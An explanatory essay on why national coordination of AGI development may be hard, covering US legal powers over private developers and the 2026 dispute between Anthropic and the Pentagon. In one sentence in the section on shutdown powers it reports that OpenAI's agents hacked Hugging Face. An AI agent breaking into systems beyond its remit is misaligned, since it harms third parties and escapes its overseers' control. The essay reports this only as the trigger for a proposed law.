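# Private frontier-AI developers and state programmes: why national coordination of AGI development may be hard to achieve

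## What a state programme for AGI would mean, and who builds frontier AI now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and US government documents since September 2026 use the term "super intelligence" instead. The organisations closest to building one are private companies, most of them American, funded by investors and customers. Since 2024 a number of researchers and policymakers have argued that work with such consequences for national security should not be left wholly to private companies, and many of them take the wartime atomic bomb project as their model. Whether a government could repeat that effort for AGI depends partly on its legal powers and partly on how the AI industry works, which differs a good deal from how physics worked in the 1940s.

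### Models, weights and compute

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. These start out close to random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. The calculations run on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Developers need this processing power, known as compute, both to train a model and to run it each time a customer asks it a question. Some developers own their data centres, and others rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

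Weights and compute pose different problems for a government. A thief can copy a model's weights, possibly without the developer noticing, and then needs only enough chips to run the model. A data centre can't be copied, and its size and electricity use make its owner easy to find. A government that wants to decide who may train a frontier model will therefore look first to the chips. If it fears theft, it will focus on the weights and on what researchers know about producing them.

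People who call for a Manhattan Project for AGI may want the government to direct the work, by deciding what developers build, when and for whom, or to secure it, by protecting models and research from theft and misuse. The debate often conflates these aims. National coordination means being able to do both. A government could manage one without the other. It could guard a company's data centres and vet its staff while management still chose the products, or it could order a model for the armed forces and then lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service.

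*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's inquiry into how to set up and protect a national project, makes the bluntest case for securing frontier research. It describes that research as open to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and says all the leading American laboratories have "almost certainly" been penetrated already. Outsiders can do little to check this, since companies and intelligence services both have reasons to keep such cases quiet. But if the claim is even roughly right, a government that sped up the work before securing it would also speed up its rival's progress.

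### The forms a state programme could take

A state programme is AGI development that a government owns, commands or pays for, as opposed to private development that it regulates. In the purest form, a state laboratory, the government builds the data centres, hires the researchers directly or through a contractor, and trains its own models. Existing companies could carry on alongside the laboratory, but they would compete with it for chips and staff.

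Nationalization avoids the slow start because the state takes ownership or control of a company that already has staff, machines and models. It may not end rivalry either, unless the state takes over every leading developer.

In a forced merger, the government makes several developers pool their researchers and compute in one project, whoever owns them on paper. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government has put AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and sketches a possible route to that point. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence orders and scarce goods, might let the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept government contracts. If the project then monopolized the necessary computing resources, nobody outside it could carry out a frontier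 training run. Shareholders would still own the companies, but government control of compute could make the result look much like nationalization. Whether the act allows this is a legal question.

In a public–private partnership, the government signs long contracts with developers and cloud providers, or forms a joint venture with them, and gains a say over the work it pays for. Defence ministries buy aircraft in much the same way. In a still looser arrangement, sometimes called soft nationalization, the state gradually gains control through contracts, rules, security demands and shareholdings, while ownership stays mostly private. A state programme of this kind is hard to tell from ordinary regulation.

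Each form of state programme has its own difficulty. A state laboratory needs technical and managerial skill inside government. A partnership can draw on companies for those skills, but only while the companies cooperate and tell officials what they are doing.

### Two proposals from 2024

*America's Superintelligence Project* reports that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed a state AGI programme for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called this a forecast and not a recommendation, although he plainly thought the alternative was worse.

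His first reason was security. He wrote that a private company probably could not protect its model weights at all against the full effort of a state such as China. Protection would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure government facilities, and physical defence of the data centres. He thought security alone was nearly enough to require a government project.

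Aschenbrenner also asked who should command superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expected it to be the most powerful military weapon, and he did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control it. He argued that courts, the constitution and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders had long restrained the US government, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also favoured a state programme for safety reasons. A developer with doubts about its next model might want to delay training for three months, but a company that waited alone would lose ground to its competitors, and he doubted that regulators could act fast enough to make every company wait. Finally, he argued that only a government could lead a coalition of democracies and enforce limits on the spread of the technology.

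He thought the project could take the form of literal nationalization, but he expected something smoother, perhaps a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and the government, or a relationship like the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site somewhere between late 2026 and 2028. Once the danger had passed, companies could return to civilian uses, as Boeing had turned its experience with bombers into the 707 airliner.

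That window has only just opened, so the forecast has not failed. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to be late. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for an early grant of $6,000, and that an American committee ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb for most of 1941. His analogy with nuclear weapons looks weaker. Electricity, steel and computing all became essential to armies, but in each case the state remained one customer among many and added its secrets in the last steps of production. With nuclear weapons, unusually, the state controlled almost the whole chain. If AGI is a general input like electricity, a government can protect its military uses and leave the rest of the industry alone. The best reply is that model weights differ from electricity because a rival who steals them gets the general capability itself, with no secret last step left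 to reproduce. So I don't expect the analogy with electricity to settle the matter. Much depends on how much extra work it takes to turn a general model into a useful weapon.

The second proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The commission's annual report, *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024), called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the report's first recommendation, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report.

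Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to fund them. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which gives orders top priority for national defence. The recommendation contains no budget and no requirement to protect model weights or vet researchers. Its definition of AGI is also demanding and slightly inconsistent: systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first condition but not the second, which would make it hard to decide whether the programme had succeeded.

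The members' stated reasons concerned China. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report described the two countries as "neck and neck" and said that which one led depended on the technology. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and should assume that Chinese progress could surprise it at any time. He said the programme had to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the risk that people lose control of such a system, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government.

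Despite its wartime title, the Commission's plan was a partnership to direct and speed up the work. Aschenbrenner wanted much more, including command, secrecy and the effective merger of companies. Some critics accept a large national effort but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued for a public, civilian effort like the Apollo programme that would spread AI through the economy. They feared that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as it had come to distrust nuclear power because of its association with weapons. They also feared that such a project would draw the United States into a contest to build power stations and data centres, at which China excels. They objected mainly to secrecy and did not settle how a government would protect the most capable models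 while spreading their use, though they too wanted heavy spending on security research.

### The Manhattan Project beside today's industry

In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, Stine (2009) recounts how the Army Corps of Engineers took on the bomb in 1942 and set up a special district to manage it. The project had a design laboratory at Los Alamos, uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium reactors at Hanford. The federal government owned these sites and set the project's goal. Kuiken's point about contracts still holds, because companies such as DuPont ran plants for the government, and the University of California operated Los Alamos and employed most of its civilian scientists.

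Today, companies and their shareholders own the models and most of the data centres, and the researchers work for those companies under ordinary employment contracts. A US government that wanted its own project would have to acquire or borrow nearly everything that the Army built for itself.

The customers differ even more. The government was the only customer for the bomb, and Stine treats this as one of the main reasons the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to energy research, where private buyers decide whether a technology succeeds. She adds that the bomb was a single, clear goal, while energy policy has pursued several conflicting ones. Frontier AI resembles energy more than the bomb in both respects. Businesses and households buy the same models that interest the armed forces, so a project that reserved the best models for the state would take products away from paying customers. Congress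 would also be harder to keep at a distance than it was in February 1944, when its leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque for a project they knew almost nothing about.

People most often compare a state AGI programme with the Manhattan Project on cost. The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and took 0.4% of US gross domestic product in its peak year. Chessen and Martell put the same share of today's economy at roughly $100 billion a year, though with US output near $30 trillion, it is closer to $120 billion. For private spending, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected at the end of October 2026 to spend that year on buildings and equipment.

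| | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost, 1942–46 (Stine) | $2.2 billion; $22 billion in 2008 dollars | – |
| Manhattan Project, peak year, scaled to today's economy (Stine; Chessen and Martell) | about $100–120 billion | 0.4% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | about 2.4%, taking output as $30 trillion |

Four companies plan to spend about six times as much in one year, relative to the size of the economy, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Their planned spending is about 33 times the project's total cost, but that figure overstates the gap because it doesn't account for inflation since 2008.

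These figures do not show what an AGI project would cost. Most of the money buys capacity for commercial customers, and the totals do not list spending on training frontier models separately. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, the most of the four, and says the majority is for AWS, its cloud business, which rents computers to companies for all kinds of work. In the third quarter AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion. The totals are also worldwide, and they omit salaries and other running costs, which the Manhattan Project's figure includes. A state programme would not need to match $725 billion a year, but it would need a large number of the same chips, which companies now use to serve paying customers.

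The comparison shows that private money is available on a scale that once only a state at war could provide. That removes one of the strongest reasons for a public project and leaves a government with less to offer companies in return for control.

### Who builds frontier AI now

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind laboratory; Meta; and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. China also has several developers, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cited one unnamed person in putting OpenAI's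 revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion, and noted that the two companies have counted revenue differently. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Investors value both companies far above those sums. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, and OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A government that bought both at those prices would pay more than $2.3 trillion, not including the cost of training its own models.

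Even a government that chose a cheaper form of control would face five obstacles in the way the industry works. Developers keep their methods and plans secret from competitors, and often from the officials who would have to direct or protect the work. Investors have paid for growth, so a company that slows down or reserves its best model for the state puts their returns at risk. Many developers depend on cloud providers and chip makers for their compute, so controlling the developer alone may not be enough. Researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor, a new company or another country. Other governments also have a stake in companies that Washington might want to treat as national assets, through foreign investors, including sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), and through data centres and customers abroad.

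## What powers the US government has over private AI developers

Several laws let the US government compel AI companies to do particular things, such as fill a defence order ahead of other work or keep a technology from foreigners. Each law has its own conditions, and none lets the president order companies to do whatever a state programme needs. The strongest, the Defense Production Act, gives the president wide power over who gets scarce goods and services. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could use it to make a company build something new, and courts have rarely had to decide. The government would almost certainly need a new law to take over a developer outright.

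### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give an order a priority rating, and the supplier must then fill it before its other customers' orders. The president only has to deem this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the Commerce Department's rules, suppliers pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so a rated order for AI services could also give the developer priority at its cloud provider. The act shields a company from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

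Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats this part of the law as settled. For AI, a priority order would put the armed forces' requests to a model ahead of those from commercial customers when computing power ran short. The government would get the same product as everyone else, only sooner, so the power does little to direct research.

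Title I goes further. It lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The single project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would rely on this power to control compute. Title I arguably covers compute, since data centres are facilities and cloud computing is a service. But the feasibility of such measures is contested, as that paper acknowledges, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

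A government monopoly of AI chips would also have to meet a stricter test. Before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says any use of Title I requires these findings, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, so ordinary priority orders don't need them. While developers compete for advanced chips, a president could make a plausible case for scarcity. The hardship finding would be harder to justify, because a monopoly would itself cut off the civilian buyers the test is meant to protect.

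James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used the act's allocation power since the Korean War. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists other uses of the act: medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, baby formula in 2022, power and gas for California utilities, and food and water for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. In these cases the government mostly wanted more of something companies already made, or faster delivery, or delivery to a particular place.

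Congress can also let the act lapse, because most of it expires unless renewed. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, would move the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed a stopgap law with a set of such extensions on 2 September, so the act appears to run until December. Congressional leaders expected to pass another stopgap but had not agreed on its contents, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

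A House committee approved a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would extend the act to September 2031 but let the president use the priority powers only in a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies himself. Another clause, in the text published by Bill Sponsor, might matter more to an AGI project. It would cap control of a material's civilian distribution at one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. A project that relied on a monopoly of chips would probably need that control for longer.

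### Products a company does not offer

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The act has long been ambiguous about whether the government can compel a company to supply something it doesn't sell to anyone, and the threat made that a practical question.

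Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have said yes. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that Congress would have granted such a power clearly if it had meant to. The Commerce Department's regulation gives him some support, because it lets a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have also become less willing to find vast powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court had recently used that principle, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

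Much then depends on what counts as a new product. Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government can argue that the model and its weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic can answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. The regulation lets a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, again unless the Commerce Department says otherwise. But the allocation power expressly covers conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also written about applying the act to AI, did not consider either side's argument a "slam dunk".

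The government would find it harder to force Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in limits. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one federal magistrate judge refused to order. The comparison is limited because the FBI relied on a much weaker law. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because a developer could argue that its training choices are editorial, like a publisher's. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some curation by algorithm is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends.

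A state AGI programme would need more than either of these. The government might want a new model trained to its specifications, or the weights of a developer's best model. The leading American companies train new models all the time, so the government could say that it was buying work they already do. But they mostly sell access to finished models and rarely hand over the weights of their best ones. On Baker's reading, they could refuse both demands. The act therefore gives the government much more power to demand an existing service than to decide what developers build next.

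Even so, a company might not want to risk defying a demand. According to Bullock, it would probably comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court for an emergency order, which can take days. Baker notes that the possibility of using such a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. This leverage depends on the company believing that the government might win in court, which is harder to believe when a demand has no precedent. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the act to compel a product that its maker considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

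Requests for information are less intrusive. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a separate part of the act, Title VII, to make companies report any plans to train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They also had to report the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, but did not have to run any particular test. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on this use of the act. A later president could try again, but officials would only learn what a company is doing. If they passed on its trade secrets, the government might owe the company compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

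The act also lacks a clear power to shut down a dangerous model. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors introduced it after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. The bill suggests that at least some lawmakers see a gap in the government's current powers.

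### Export controls on models

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can add a technology to its control list by regulation, or tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. It can do so on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the law exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

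The Commerce Department first applied its export-control powers directly to model weights in January 2025. Its rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so no court has tested controls on weights. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could argue that such controls restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. That reasoning may not extend to weights, because people can't read them the way they read source code.

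The US government could use export controls to secure AI development. It could require a licence before model weights left the country, and it could make companies restrict which of their foreign employees saw controlled research. Restricting employees' access would hurt an industry that recruits worldwide. Controls on weights also leave a gap, because a foreign customer can use a model over the internet without holding the weights, and the Commerce Department's older guidance treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. Nor do export controls let the government make a company train a model for the state.

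### Supply-chain-risk designation

The government can also refuse to do business with a company. A defence procurement statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert those systems. Officials must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. A 2018 law gives other agencies similar powers, but it requires notice to the supplier and lets the supplier challenge the exclusion in a federal appeals court.

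Congress wrote these laws to address foreign sabotage, such as hidden functions in telecoms equipment. Using them to punish an American company for disagreeing about contract terms is hard to justify. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the designation went beyond the statute and that the required findings did not hold up. Rozenshtein also saw a contradiction in Hegseth calling the company a supply-chain risk while threatening to compel it to supply its technology because national defence needed it.

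A designation can still hurt a company, which loses its government work, and contractors may have to stop using its products in theirs. The pressure depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from these customers. But carrying out the threat pushes the developer out of the national effort, so it is a poor way to get a company to join.

### Patent secrecy and classification

The government could keep the Manhattan Project's research secret partly because it controlled the project, but it has narrower tools for private research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency warns that publishing a patent would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. An inventor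 who breaks the order faces up to two years in prison.

Several thousand secrecy orders are in force, but they do little to restrict frontier AI. An order usually begins with a patent application, so a developer can avoid one by not applying. Developers mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets anyway, and they don't typically patent model weights.

Classification has a similar limit. The executive order that has set the rules since 2009 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. Officials could classify a model that a company trained under a defence contract, but not research that the company had paid for itself.

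Congress has made one major exception, the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no government contract. In 1979 the government used the Act to win a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar material. Congress could try to treat some AI research the same way, but it has not done so. It would have to define which parts are secret in a field whose methods are largely general and whose customers use the results every day.

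### The steel seizure and the need for Congress

A president frustrated by these limits might try to seize the companies. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when a steel strike threatened production for the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

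Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and the president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep factories running. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize property in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act contained procedures for taking property at the time, but the government had told the court that they were too slow and cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let those provisions lapse in 1953.

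Lawyers now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. A president who used the Defense Production Act to allocate chips would claim the strongest position, and a court would have to decide whether the act allows it. A president who seized a developer without a statute would probably be in the weakest position, or at best the uncertain one.

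A 1948 law on military service may be an exception. It lets the president take possession of a company's plant and run it if the company refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. The government would have to persuade a court that a general-purpose model is such an article and that a software company is such a plant. A court might accept this in a grave emergency, but it would be a bold reading of a law written for factories and mines.

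The president would find it far easier to take over an AI developer with Congress's support. Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, extends to company shares as well as land. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", so the owners could still dispute the price.

### What control of Anthropic might cost

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that seizing the company might cost surprisingly little. It starts with an imaginary company with a single class of 100 million shares trading at $2 each. If the government takes every share at the market price, it pays $200 million. If it takes only 51%, it pays $102 million and can still choose the board, which chooses the managers. The remaining shareholders might sue, but they would have a weaker case if the company carried on much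 as before.

Porcaro describes two special Anthropic shares that carry control of the company but little or no claim on its economic value. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board. The other gives a founders' company 50.1% of the votes. At the price of November's share sale, 51% of the ordinary shares would cost the government about $560 billion, and the founders could still outvote it. To control the company, the government would need the two special shares and possibly no others. Porcaro thinks compensation for these would be more than zero but could be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking.

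Takings law gives him some support. Courts generally look at what the owner has lost rather than what the government has gained, and the trust and the founders would lose votes that pay no dividends. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, which they bought after Anthropic had warned that the trust might act against their financial interests. A public benefit corporation also need not always put profit first. These shareholders may also struggle to sue. The government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG's equity when it rescued the company in 2008, and a federal appeals court later held that a large shareholder could not sue over this because the claim belonged to AIG.

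But control of a company has a value of its own. Buyers in ordinary takeovers often pay around 30% above the market price, partly to get control. If a court used that premium as a guide, the two shares would cost about $330 billion at November's valuation of $1.1 trillion. A court might choose a much lower figure because the special shares have no normal market, and there is no close precedent for which method to use.

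The bigger weakness is that the government could face further compensation claims after the purchase. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held that its owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. Two years later the court made the government repay a coal company's losses from a wage increase under wartime control. If the government took Anthropic's control shares and then reserved the best model for the armed forces, ordinary shareholders could say that it had taken their property too. The discount would therefore be safest if the government changed very little, but then it would have less reason to take control.

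The company could also make the plan harder by adopting a rule that founders' shares become ordinary shares if the government seizes them. Founders' shares often convert this way already when they change hands, but it is also unclear whether a rule aimed at seizure would survive in court. Porcaro calls the approach novel and doesn't expect anyone to try it soon. His argument is most useful as a warning that the price of controlling a company may differ from its stock-market value.

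### Running a developer after taking it

A legal victory would give the government control of the developer's board, contracts and weights, but the government would still have to persuade researchers to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. Porcaro expects engineers to leave. Their departure would matter because an AI developer depends on its researchers to keep producing better models. The steel mills in 1952 were a much easier case, since the government asked the companies' presidents to stay on as its managers, and the mills went on making the same steel with the same workers.

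The weights would still work after the researchers left. Having them might be enough if the government mainly wanted to protect an existing model or use it for a few months in an emergency, provided it still had the chips and some engineers to run it. To get AGI, the government would need the company to keep training new models while its competitors did the same.

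## The dispute between Anthropic and the US government in 2026

The US government put pressure on Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon threatened to end the company's military work unless it dropped two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused, lost the work and went to court. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

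### Two limits on military use

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

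In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to surveillance because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a programme could be legal and still, in the company's view, violate fundamental rights. A more reliable model might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the objection to surveillance.

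Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government chose the designation, so no court has had to decide whether the act permits such an order.

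### The argument over who sets the terms

The government's case starts from the principle that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, the president commands the armed forces, and voters can replace both but not Anthropic's managers. When those managers forbid something the law allows, they add a rule that no legislature passed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority and operational control belong to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

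Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit, which commanders can't rely on when planning an operation. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Officials also feared that a later version of Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour during training.

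The Pentagon's contractors make national coordination harder. In November, Michael said on CNBC that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a tool they can't use for their work puts it at risk. But he listed battlefield management and weapons development as forbidden uses, and these go well beyond the two limits in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reprinted his remarks, also cited a CNBC report that the armed forces had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

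Anthropic claimed a seller's ordinary right to decide what it sells, not a say in military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It could also argue that the maker of a product usually knows best where the product fails. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. That point helps both sides, since a limit that has never mattered is easy for either of them to concede.

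The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that has openly declined a sale. An army can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that may withhold its product for some lawful missions, and no court has ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The president's order and the designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other users would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

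Hegseth then went further and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have threatened the company's survival, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and rent computing power to Anthropic. No statute gave Hegseth the power to order such a boycott. The formal designations, which Anthropic received on 4 March, covered the use of its products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told customers they could keep using Claude for everything else.

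On 2 March, Michael signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Section 4713 of Title 41) |
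|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Agencies it can affect | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, and possibly civilian agencies after a review |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
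| Position on 20 November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing undecided |

### Retaliation or a contract dispute

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and officials had supplied much of the evidence. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and it announced the punishment before making the findings the law requires.

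Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She concluded that Section 3252 deals with hostile saboteurs and does not cover a company that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, or even see what users type. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" model.

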